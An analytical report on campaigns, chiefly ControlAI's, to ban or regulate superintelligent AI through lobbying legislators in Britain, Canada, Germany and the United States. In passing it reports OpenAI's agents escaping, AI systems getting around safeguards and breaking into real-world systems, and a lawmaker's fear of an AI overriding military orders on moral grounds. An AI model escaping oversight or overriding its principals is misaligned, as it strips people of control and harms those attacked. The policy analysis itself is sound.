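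The draft would affect work that companies do today. Deliberately making a system materially better at hacking autonomously counts as facilitating superintelligence and carries the same maximum penalty, even if the system is far from superintelligent. A British company that trained such a system to find weaknesses before criminals did could be prosecuted, and the public benefit wouldn't excuse it. The ban on automated AI research is easier to comply with. It applies only if the AI system influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore comply by having someone approve each stage, but it's unclear how carefully that person would have to check.

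ControlAI seems to have changed its mind about how to regulate computing power. The draft contains none of the licences or fixed thresholds that García Martínez described in 2025. It leaves such details to the home secretary, who could also order inspections and suspend work. Putting the Home Office in charge fits ControlAI's presentation of superintelligence as a security threat. The penalty for ignoring the precautions on skills mistakenly refers to subsection 13(7), which is about reviewing an assessment, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence.

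The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban and convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting about it in each half of the year. The government would also have to plan for another country building superintelligence, and rehearse those plans every six months. Britain can't legislate for a treaty, so the bill would only require the home secretary to try to secure one. Work done wholly overseas would remain legal, a large exception because most of the leading companies are American. Sobel admits in his PoliticsHome article that the bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but thinks it would make the government face the problem.

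Ministers refused to back the bill on the day he introduced it. They said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but did not rule out narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Parliament set the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November. The Commons debates private members' bills on a limited number of Fridays, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind others. If time runs out, a single MP can stop a bill from going forward by shouting "object". It's unclear whether the House reached Sobel's bill that day. Mondaq had expected the bill to make little further progress without the government's support.

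### From 125 supporters to 70 signatures

The letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, was dated 11 September, three days after the government publicly rejected the bill. The signatories were therefore asking him to overrule his ministers. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government didn't change its position.

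The letter came from MPs and peers, so its signatories should be compared with the 93 of ControlAI's 125 supporters who sit at Westminster. At most, about three quarters of the 93 moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. If 20 of the signatories were new to the campaign, the share would fall to a little over half. ControlAI has published both lists, so matching the names would give the actual figure.

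Even then, a missing name wouldn't prove opposition to a ban. Some supporters may have been away, and any who had joined Burnham's government would have been bound by its position. Individual supporters' speeches in Parliament are more informative. Viscount Camrose, one of the six supporters at the top of ControlAI's page, spoke for the Conservative front bench in the debate on 8 January. He asked for an internationally agreed definition of human-level AI, better coordinated global standards, and work on aligning AI with human goals, but not for a ban. His speech is compatible with the statement he signed, so being on the list of 125 doesn't imply that someone would vote for Sobel's bill.

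Still, the letter was an advance for ControlAI. In early 2025 its supporters were asking Labour to keep a manifesto promise. By September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians had publicly backed a specific bill that included life sentences, knowing the government opposed it.

### Committees and the prime minister in the autumn

The committees that took up AI that September were responding to the same summer of incidents. On 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan, who had become minister for AI and now attended Cabinet. In its letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee asked him for an update on several AI issues, beginning with the escape of OpenAI's agents.

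Sobel's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further, asking for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator because of the scale of the threat to human rights. This is close to the campaign statement's request for binding rules but broader, since the statement concerns only the most powerful systems. It is also broader than Sobel's own proposal, which would leave most AI alone. Mondaq reported that Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter asking the United Nations to intervene in what he called "the unsafe development of super intelligence". He shared the campaign's view that the problem needs an international answer, but his wording allows that superintelligence might be developed safely, which ControlAI thinks is impossible.

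On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was at a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He was especially worried about AI that builds better AI without human involvement. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some of its services offline.

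This was a marked change from January, when ministers had spoken mostly about growth and existing regulators. Burnham promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, as the September letter had asked. He wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit, which International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

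The content of the compact is much milder than the campaign's proposals. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

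The announcement mentions neither a ban on superintelligence nor an AI bill. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so Labour had still not introduced the binding rules it promised in 2024. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill imposes legal duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers, but not on AI development.

Burnham met part of one of Fairfax's three demands. He accepted the need for an international agreement but not for a prohibition, and he warned of "significant harm" where Fairfax had wanted the word "extinction". Even an agreement on these terms will be hard to get, because Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and is due to still be in office during the Manchester summit. Neville-Jones's objection from January therefore applies to the compact as well.

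Burnham and ControlAI now agree on more than they did. Both regard AI that improves itself as a turning point and say that humans must keep control. ControlAI's draft bill would make unsupervised AI research a crime, while Burnham would have companies disclose their work and let experts check it. Burnham's approach makes sense if testing can show that a very powerful system is controllable. Miotti believes that nobody could control superintelligence, and he had already argued in his radio station article that merely slowing its development would do nothing about the risk of extinction. If he is right, a compact that lets companies continue after passing an inspection would permit what he wants governments to forbid.

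## Has ControlAI's method worked in the United States, Canada and Germany?

ControlAI calls the United Kingdom its "proof of concept". It took its briefings to the United States and Canada in 2025 and to Germany around the end of that year. In March 2026 Miotti wrote that the early results show "our playbook can be replicated across borders". The best evidence for this comes from Canada, where one employee met more than 100 lawmakers and more than 30 publicly backed an international ban on superintelligence. The American campaign has mostly reached congressional staff, and the German one has produced little that outsiders can check.

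### Meetings per campaigner

In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues wrote that about one ControlAI staff member had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. In May lgonza gave the same totals, but for about 1.2 full-time staff over nine months. ControlAI's American page dates the first briefings to mid-2025, which fits nine months better, though there may have been few briefings in the early months. The page's total of over 100 briefings is roughly the sum of the earlier counts of members and offices, so it doesn't show much progress since the spring.

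In Canada, Samuel Buteau had briefed 89 lawmakers by April and 100 by May. ControlAI's Canadian page now lists a total of more than 120 in just over nine months. Buteau met 34 of them in February 2026 alone, more than one per working day.

Germany must account for at least 11 meetings, because Miotti's March figure for Canada and Germany together was just over 100 and Canada had reached only 89 by April. The German meetings were probably recent. ControlAI's first entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, dates from 19 January 2026, and the group reported no spending and no lobbying staff for February to December 2025.

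| Country | Who was met | Staff and period | Per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 members of Congress | 1.2 for nine months, or about 1 for five | 2 to 4 |
| United States | 90+ congressional offices | As above | 8 to 18 |
| Canada | 120+ MPs and senators | 1 for just over nine months | About 13 |
| Germany | At least 11 lawmakers | 1 for two or three months | At least 4 |
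| United Kingdom (García Martínez only) | 140 first briefings | 1 for about 17 months | About 8 |

These rates measure different things. An American office counts even if the campaigner met only a junior staffer. The British row leaves out repeat meetings and includes 14 briefings attended only by staff. The Canadian figure counts lawmakers rather than meetings, so one meeting with three MPs counts as three. Even so, 13 lawmakers a month is a lot for one person.

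If ControlAI had $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. Each campaigner would have to meet between five and ten of the 535 voting members a month, up from two to four now. Miotti and colleagues admit that the campaigners may spend much of their time with staffers instead. According to Amadori, ControlAI is also setting up volunteer groups around the country to meet their own federal representatives.

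Miotti and colleagues say that Canada is the "best proof" that most reasonably smart people can get good results with some mentoring, because Buteau had no previous policy experience. But he was an AI researcher who had worked with Bengio. Few new recruits have that background, and it must help in a meeting about what AI scientists fear.

ControlAI wasn't entirely new to Washington either when it began briefing legislators there on superintelligence. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists two hired lobbyists who worked for the group on bills against deepfakes, its earlier cause. One of them, Jennifer Bell, had been an assistant to John Thune, who later became Senate majority leader. The listing doesn't connect either lobbyist with the superintelligence briefings, so ControlAI may well have started those by cold outreach.

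### What Canadian records confirm

British MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so ControlAI's British briefings are hard to verify. In Canada, lobbyists must report every arranged conversation with a designated office holder, a category that includes MPs and senators, according to the Registry of Lobbyists' *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*. Lobbied's *Samuel Buteau*, a web page that draws on those reports, listed 114 communications in the year to August 2026. One entry from June names three MPs, so the total is compatible with ControlAI's claim of more than 120 lawmakers, although some of the conversations may have been with people Buteau had already met.

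Miotti and colleagues write that Buteau held more meetings with representatives in February than any other lobbyist or advocate in Canada. A table from the Registry of Lobbyists lists 27 reports for ControlAI in one period, just behind several other groups, including the Chicken Farmers of Canada with 28. It is impressive that one man kept pace with established trade associations, but he wasn't ahead of them in every period.

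ControlAI says it has testified to four Canadian committees: the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the House of Commons committees on ethics and on industry. Parliamentary records confirm at least two of these appearances. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's American director, spoke by video link to the transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026). *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, on openparliament.ca, shows that Miotti appeared before the ethics committee with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher.

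Witnesses also asked for what ControlAI wants. According to the Canadian House of Commons record, one told the ethics committee that Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that poses an extinction risk, and begin negotiating an agreement to prohibit it. Lord Fairfax made almost the same demands of the British government.

Miotti and colleagues go further and say the briefings led to the hearings. A witness list can't confirm this, because it shows who appeared but not why the committee took up the subject. The hearings covered more than superintelligence. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who appeared beside Leahy, told senators that Canada needed to update its laws to deal with AI. Miotti's panel included the Human Line Project, which is concerned with psychological harm from chatbots, and AI Governance and Safety Canada, a separate advocacy group. Committees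 would probably have studied AI without prompting from ControlAI.

The briefings more plausibly influenced the choice of witnesses. Besides ControlAI's own staff, committees heard from Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk), and the AI researcher David Krueger. Committees looking for AI experts would not by chance have picked so many people who worry about extinction.

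### From regulation to prohibition

ControlAI's Canadian statement explicitly calls for a ban on superintelligence, whereas the first British supporters signed a request for binding regulation. Signatories ask the Canadian government to seek an agreement with other countries that would impose the ban on a "trust but verify" basis, a phrase from Cold War arms control. Unlike the British statement, the Canadian one also defines superintelligence, describing it as systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

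The Canadian request is easier to accept in another respect. It calls for the government to negotiate with other countries and imposes no duties on Canadian companies, so a Liberal MP can support it without demanding a domestic law from a Liberal government.

AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators backed the statement when ControlAI launched it, a few days before the government published its national AI strategy. It names 16 of them: three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, an independent, seven senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. The total seems to include the rest of the Bloc's MPs, so Champoux's signature probably accounts for about half of ControlAI's Canadian supporters. It's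 also unclear how many of the supporters Buteau had briefed, so the Canadian total is a poor basis for a conversion rate.

The German campaign also moved towards a ban. On the morning of 19 January 2026 ControlAI wrote in the lobby register that it wanted safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, according to the Bundestag's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026). That version of the entry lasted less than nine hours, so it may have been a first attempt at the form. By April ControlAI's German statement called for prohibition in the same words as the Canadian one. It mistakenly said that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement that would protect Germans, and the page also invited members of the House of Lords to sign. It listed one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias Mieves.

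ControlAI lists no supporters on its American page, where it asks for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It has also written a draft bill, which Miotti said in September 2026 it had shared with congressional offices in both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and economic competitiveness. It is separate from the Sanders–Casar ban, which would also pause advanced AI until there are federal rules, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Miotti doesn't name anyone willing to sponsor ControlAI's bill. Congressional offices often receive draft bills from outside groups, so a sponsor from each party would be the next useful evidence.

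### Does support in one country help in the next?

Miotti and colleagues argue that repeating a success should be much easier than achieving it the first time. They expect the public list of more than 100 British supporters to make it easier for other lawmakers, including those in other countries, to take a similar position.

ControlAI's method seems to have worked well in Canada. Its 30 supporters there hold 6.7% of Parliament's 448 seats (343 in the House of Commons and 105 in the Senate). ControlAI had the support of about the same share of the UK Parliament in May 2026, after three campaigners had worked for roughly a year and a half. In Canada, one campaigner reached that share within about a year, and with a stronger request. Counting only the 16 named supporters lowers the Canadian share to 3.6%, which is still good progress for one person.

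The British campaign recruited 16 supporters in its first three months with no earlier success to point to, while the German campaign had one after a similar period, even though it could cite more than 100 British supporters. The comparison is uneven because the German campaign had fewer staff and asked more of legislators, but British support evidently didn't make the first German signatures easy to get. It may help more in Canada, which shares a language and a parliamentary system with Britain.

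Other factors may also explain ControlAI's Canadian results. By the time Buteau started, ControlAI had spent about a year improving its briefing in Britain. AI was in the news more often, and Bengio had been warning Canadians about it for years. ControlAI could separate some of these causes by mentioning the British supporters in only half of its invitations.

By the autumn of 2026 the effect of ControlAI's briefings would have been harder to detect, because politicians in many countries had become alarmed at the same time. On 22 September Canada and Germany were among 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes their statement, which cites AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The statement proposes exploring an international institution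 to set standards and enable verification, and the article mentions no prohibition. Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey also signed, though ControlAI had not reported briefing lawmakers in any of them.

Three days later, Franziska Brantner, a leader of the Greens, cited the same incidents in a Bundestag debate that her party had requested. Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat, wanted to slow the development of new models, and a member of the far-right AfD said that nobody could want a superintelligence that acted on its own, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Konstantin von Notz, the Greens' deputy parliamentary leader, went further in response to the warnings of human extinction and called for a moratorium on new AI applications, according to *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*. ControlAI may have briefed some of these politicians, but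 the German register doesn't list individual meetings, and the incidents alone could explain what they said.

### Parties, companies and China

Members of the Canadian and German parliaments usually vote with their party, so a campaign there has to win over parties as well as individuals. Winning over a party can add names quickly, as the Bloc's signature shows. But the Bloc and the German Greens are both in opposition. The Bundestag first debated a Green motion on AI safety on 13 November and then sent it to committee, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The motion calls for binding safety requirements for AI systems that improve themselves or other AI, and for a study of how to shut such systems down in an emergency. A single German member can't introduce a bill without the backing of a parliamentary group or 5% of the house, so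 Mieves couldn't introduce one alone, as Alex Sobel did in London. Members of Congress are much freer to act alone, but their staff decide who gets to see them.

The Canadian government has not gone nearly as far as the statement. When asked at a conference in September whether AI posed an existential risk, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied, "We take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He talked instead about funding, including up to $300 million that Canada and Germany were putting into Bengio's work on safe AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a global "technology stability" body. This would be a form of international coordination, which the campaign also wants, but the body could regulate superintelligence without banning it.

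AI companies are another obstacle, though a smaller one in Canada than in the United States. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained on the same panel as Solomon that people who quote a 10% chance of extinction are passing off a "gut vibe check" as a measurement. He's right that nobody has measured it. His objection applies to Torres's cheat sheet, which depends on that figure, but not to the Canadian statement, which gives no probability. Gomez also warned that a few Silicon Valley companies might write rules that keep out competitors. A treaty banning superintelligence for everyone would largely avoid that problem, though he would presumably dislike it for other reasons.

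In Washington, campaigners face the leading AI companies and a president who told the United Nations that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. They also have to answer the argument that China will build superintelligence if America stops. When García Martínez replied to it in 2025, he did not say what America should do in that case. Miotti now proposes combining an American ban with agreements between individual countries, backed by "credible deterrence" and verified through Western control over the chips needed for training. He adds that this doesn't require a global regulator, which suits an American audience.

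His plan is more complete than hers, but it depends on conditions that may not last. Western control over chips will weaken if China learns to make chips as good, and deterring a nuclear power is itself dangerous. Canadian and German lawmakers can more easily leave these problems to others because neither country leads the race. A Canadian senator can sign the statement without giving up any advantage over China, but a member of Congress who backs the draft bill has to believe that the chip controls and the threats would work.

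## What have other US groups learned from congressional offices?

Orpheus was going from office to office in Congress two years before ControlAI gave its first American briefings. He had begun working on policy at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023 and was helping it answer a government request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. He wanted to know what people in Congress would think of his ideas, which included a licensing regime for advanced AI. Orpheus and hath write that he first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never talked to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, most weren't sure, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

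### The 2023 meetings

Orpheus got his meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy, naming his employer and mentioning the government consultation. He held 50 to 70 meetings in two months, a very high rate for one person, and he doubts he could have done so on any other subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and offices badly wanted someone to explain it.

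He began each meeting by asking whether the staffer had questions or would rather hear about his work. Most chose to hear about his work, so he described the security risks of advanced AI and his ideas for regulating it, then paused. Some staffers asked about extinction. Others wanted to know what a large language model was, how many companies were building the most advanced ones, or what to do about deepfakes. Staffers also asked how the government could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

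In about one office in ten, the staffer said the member was thinking of introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Many staffers asked for draft legislation for the licensing regime, which Orpheus didn't have. He was working on a response to the consultation, but at more than 20 pages it was far too long for the staffers, so halfway through the trip he started bringing a one-page summary. If he did it again, he would bring a short draft bill and business cards.

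Afterwards he sent everyone the finished response and wrote personally to the most interested staffers. A minority kept in touch, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work on proposals, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from them. He counts about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He couldn't predict who they would be from their party or region, though four people are too few to show a pattern.

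Orpheus regrets that he mentioned loss of control only as one item in a list of dangers. In a later review of the dialogue, he wrote that Washington had since accepted that AI matters for national security, so briefers should explain specific threats and bring specific proposals. He pointed out that America usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to develop it before its adversaries do. That response fails if nobody can control the technology. A briefer who only persuades an office that AI is powerful may therefore strengthen the case for a race.

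### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did bring a bill. Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023, and it had ten staff by early 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, described its work in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Later that year, a former employee reported in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* that CAIP had held over 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years, the vast majority in the second.

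Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members. Seeing even half of their offices every quarter would take more than 1,000 meetings a year, so he must have meant a much smaller group, probably the staff of key members and committees.

Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. He attributes this to their lack of time. He imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology covers 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. Split among 25 AI proposals, that is one hour each, or 20 to 30 minutes after interruptions. He made up these numbers to describe a plausible staffer. The former employee repeats the result as 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI as a whole, which is about 25 times too low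 on Green-Lowe's assumptions.

CAIP tried to get more of the staffers' time by starting from subjects they already followed. Its eight panel discussions on AI in areas such as education and cybersecurity reached over 150 staffers. In February 2025 it brought student teams from 14 universities to demonstrate the risks in person. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

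CAIP's main model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release if it found them inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability, reporting of large sales of AI chips, and emergency powers to deal with a system escaping human control. CAIP published the first version in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on officials. For offices that found the bill too ambitious, CAIP drafted smaller ones on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning.

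Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, according to both accounts. One edit gave a safety office more powers. Neither account names the offices, because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed. Other results are public. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, and it was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA. But its main model bill still had no powerful sponsor in May 2025, which Green-Lowe put down to the slowness of Congress. The former employee says "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact.

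CAIP didn't ask for a ban on superintelligence. Green-Lowe wrote that when he raised one with staffers, they stared blankly and soon ended the meeting, whereas talking about audits got him invited back to meet more senior people. He guessed that Congress would seriously consider stopping advanced AI in America alone only after months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

The group ran out of money soon afterwards. In 2024 several donors had each given it a six-figure sum after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the main AI safety funders turned it down, and by May it had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks. Green-Lowe blames the funders, arguing that they employ mostly academic researchers who undervalue political work and that they assess applications too informally.

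The former employee originally held a similar view, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. These mistakes are the more convincing explanation, since other advocacy groups raised money in the same period. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether CAIP's way of lobbying worked. Green-Lowe had wanted a finished plan and trusted contacts ready for when a crisis made Congress want to act, but CAIP closed about a year too early to use them.

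### PauseAI US and MIRI

PauseAI US, a non-profit largely separate from the global PauseAI movement, sends constituents to make its case to congressional offices. One of its organisers had spoken to 16 offices by late 2024 and found a few receptive even to a pause. That doesn't fit well with the blank stares CAIP reported. Both accounts are impressions from people with a policy to promote, and the two groups may have met different staffers.

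In April 2026 it held several days of training, lobbying and protest in Washington. The announcement, *PauseCon US*, promised participants meetings with all of their congressional offices, which for most Americans means two senators and a representative. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a MIRI employee who attended in a personal capacity, reports that the organiser Felix De Simone scheduled meetings for at least 60 people. It doesn't give the total number of meetings, which must be well below 180 because volunteers from the same state share senators and some offices had no time to meet. Volunteers still visited those offices and left their material.

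The volunteers first asked for a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI development, and for a public statement about extinction risk. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who helped train the volunteers, told them that a staffer had once asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy said he agreed that stopping alone would be dumb and suggested negotiating as in the Cold War, and the staffer became a little more interested.

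The MIRI employee found that meetings went best when two people attended, one to explain the technology and the other the policy. One staffer asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and another asked about the group's dealings with AI companies. The best meeting was supposed to be with Veronica Escobar, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, but she was busy voting and only had time to say hello. The employee visited only the offices of Democrats, who were then in the minority and had little say over committee hearings. The employee thought the meetings had gone well but admitted that politeness is part of a staffer's job, which makes it hard to judge how a meeting went, a difficulty Orpheus also had in 2023.

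Volunteers can meet with congressional offices without traveling to Washington. PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, and it helps them set up meetings in their own districts.

MIRI doesn't seem to have published a count of its meetings. Its best-known argument is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its staff have a chart of statements about AI risk by members of both parties, which De Simone wished he had seen before he prepared the volunteers' binders. The chart serves the same purpose as ControlAI's list of British supporters.

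### Lieu, Obernolte and the demand for a specific threat

In 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed a statement on extinction risk and said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later he told Politico that fear wasn't enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know which threat or harm a law was meant to stop. This is a reasonable request, because a law has to require or forbid something in particular.

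Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, went further and called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He accepted that AI could do serious damage, but said that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer imagined an army of evil robots. That caricatured the campaigners' argument, which doesn't depend on robots. But Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, so his case doesn't fit well with the theory that lawmakers doubt the danger because nobody has explained it to them.

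Lieu has since found something specific to legislate on. By September 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to build into every AI system a switch that lets a human shut it down.

It is harder to say whether Obernolte has changed his mind. In 2025 he backed a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) describes a bill from that spring that its sponsors say carries out the recommendations of the task force he led with Lieu. The bill covers areas such as AI crime, education and the government's own use of AI, and would not make developers liable for harm their systems cause.

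Meanwhile, other members were becoming more interested. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that forty members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans at most tasks, up from a handful in early 2023. That is about 7% of Congress, and members who discuss the danger don't necessarily believe in it. At a hearing on China, Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi said that no country's AI should be released until people know it's safe, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

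Members' worries still varied widely. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable where one member worried about officials putting sensitive data into chatbots and another about fake pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from killing someone. That is also a kind of loss of control, though campaigners seldom use it as an example.

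### September 2026

Lawmakers started asking for meetings in September 2026, after a summer of AI hacking incidents and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. Soares, who used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention, had arranged to see one representative on a Tuesday that month, but other members kept coming in. He told the magazine Intelligencer that the group moved to a conference room and left the door open, and that about six members came through, asking how much time they had and what they should do. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in his newsletter, thezvi. He also reports, without quoting Casar directly, that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, became convinced of the danger by reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

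Senators held a hearing on rogue AI the same month. According to an observer whose report Mowshowitz reprints, most of them understood terms such as "misalignment" (an AI system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). One asked whether Congress should simply make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The observer was delighted by the hearing, and a less sympathetic one might have judged it differently. Still, Congress seems to know more about AI than it did in 2023, when staffers were asking Orpheus what a language model was.

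LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, planned a closed briefing for lawmakers of both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Senate Republican leader John Thune was also discussing a safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. House Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections.

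Many members didn't want to go as far as Sanders. Moran, the co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI so that its members could learn about the subject.

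### The bills after the elections

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493), and Casar introduced it in the House the next day (H.R. 10538). The bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released. The Standard reports that the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold at which ControlAI wanted, in 2025, to require a licence. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it. The pause would therefore cover products that millions of people use, and on this description a company couldn't retrain one even to fix a dangerous fault. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could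 go to prison for up to 20 years.

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of both the ban and the kill switch would have to reintroduce their bills. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped to introduce the House ban, wants the ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the next Congress.

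The elections made that easier. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans, and Hawley already wants to act. President Donald Trump is a much bigger obstacle because he opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

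Wiblin, who wants strong regulation, thinks kill switches, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might attract that many. He doubts there is such a majority for rules strong enough to slow the race, and expects that winning one would take another shock at least as large as the summer's. Congress could also attach smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. CAIP tried this in 2025, when it submitted fifteen proposals for defence and general funding.

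The Democrats can at least set up the special committee without the president's approval. Foster and Lieu have led the push for it, and it could compel witnesses. Some members of existing committees dislike the idea because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. The anonymous sceptic who thinks Coxon was wrong may soon decide which AI bills get a hearing, because a committee's senior minority member normally becomes its chair when their party wins control.

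### Staffers or members, bills or warnings

| Group | Period | Meetings reported | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus | May–June 2023 | 50–70 with staffers | Comments on a licensing regime |
| CAIP | June 2023 to 2025 | Over 406, mostly with staffers | Compulsory audits, with a model bill |
| PauseAI US | April 2026 | Meetings for at least 60 volunteers; no total | A treaty to halt advanced AI |
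| MIRI | 2025–2026 | No published count | An international halt |
| ControlAI | Mid-2025 to spring 2026 | 18 members and 90+ offices | A global ban on superintelligence |

The groups agree that an unknown campaigner can get a meeting by email, that a page or two is better than a report, and that most of the value comes from the few offices that stay in touch. They also found that congressional offices want to know who else supports a proposal. Staffers regularly asked CAIP what other groups thought of its policy and which part of the public it represented. PauseAI US can answer the second question easily, because its volunteers are constituents.

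Other US groups had less choice about whom to meet, since most meetings in Washington are with staff. CAIP judged its progress by the seniority of the staffers it met, and was pleased to move up from junior correspondents to legislative directors and committee lawyers. These senior staffers write the bills and often stay interested after news coverage fades. Only a member can decide to sponsor a ban, though. Casar seems to have reached his view through a book, but planning a campaign around that would be risky, since he was one of 435 representatives and most members won't read the book.

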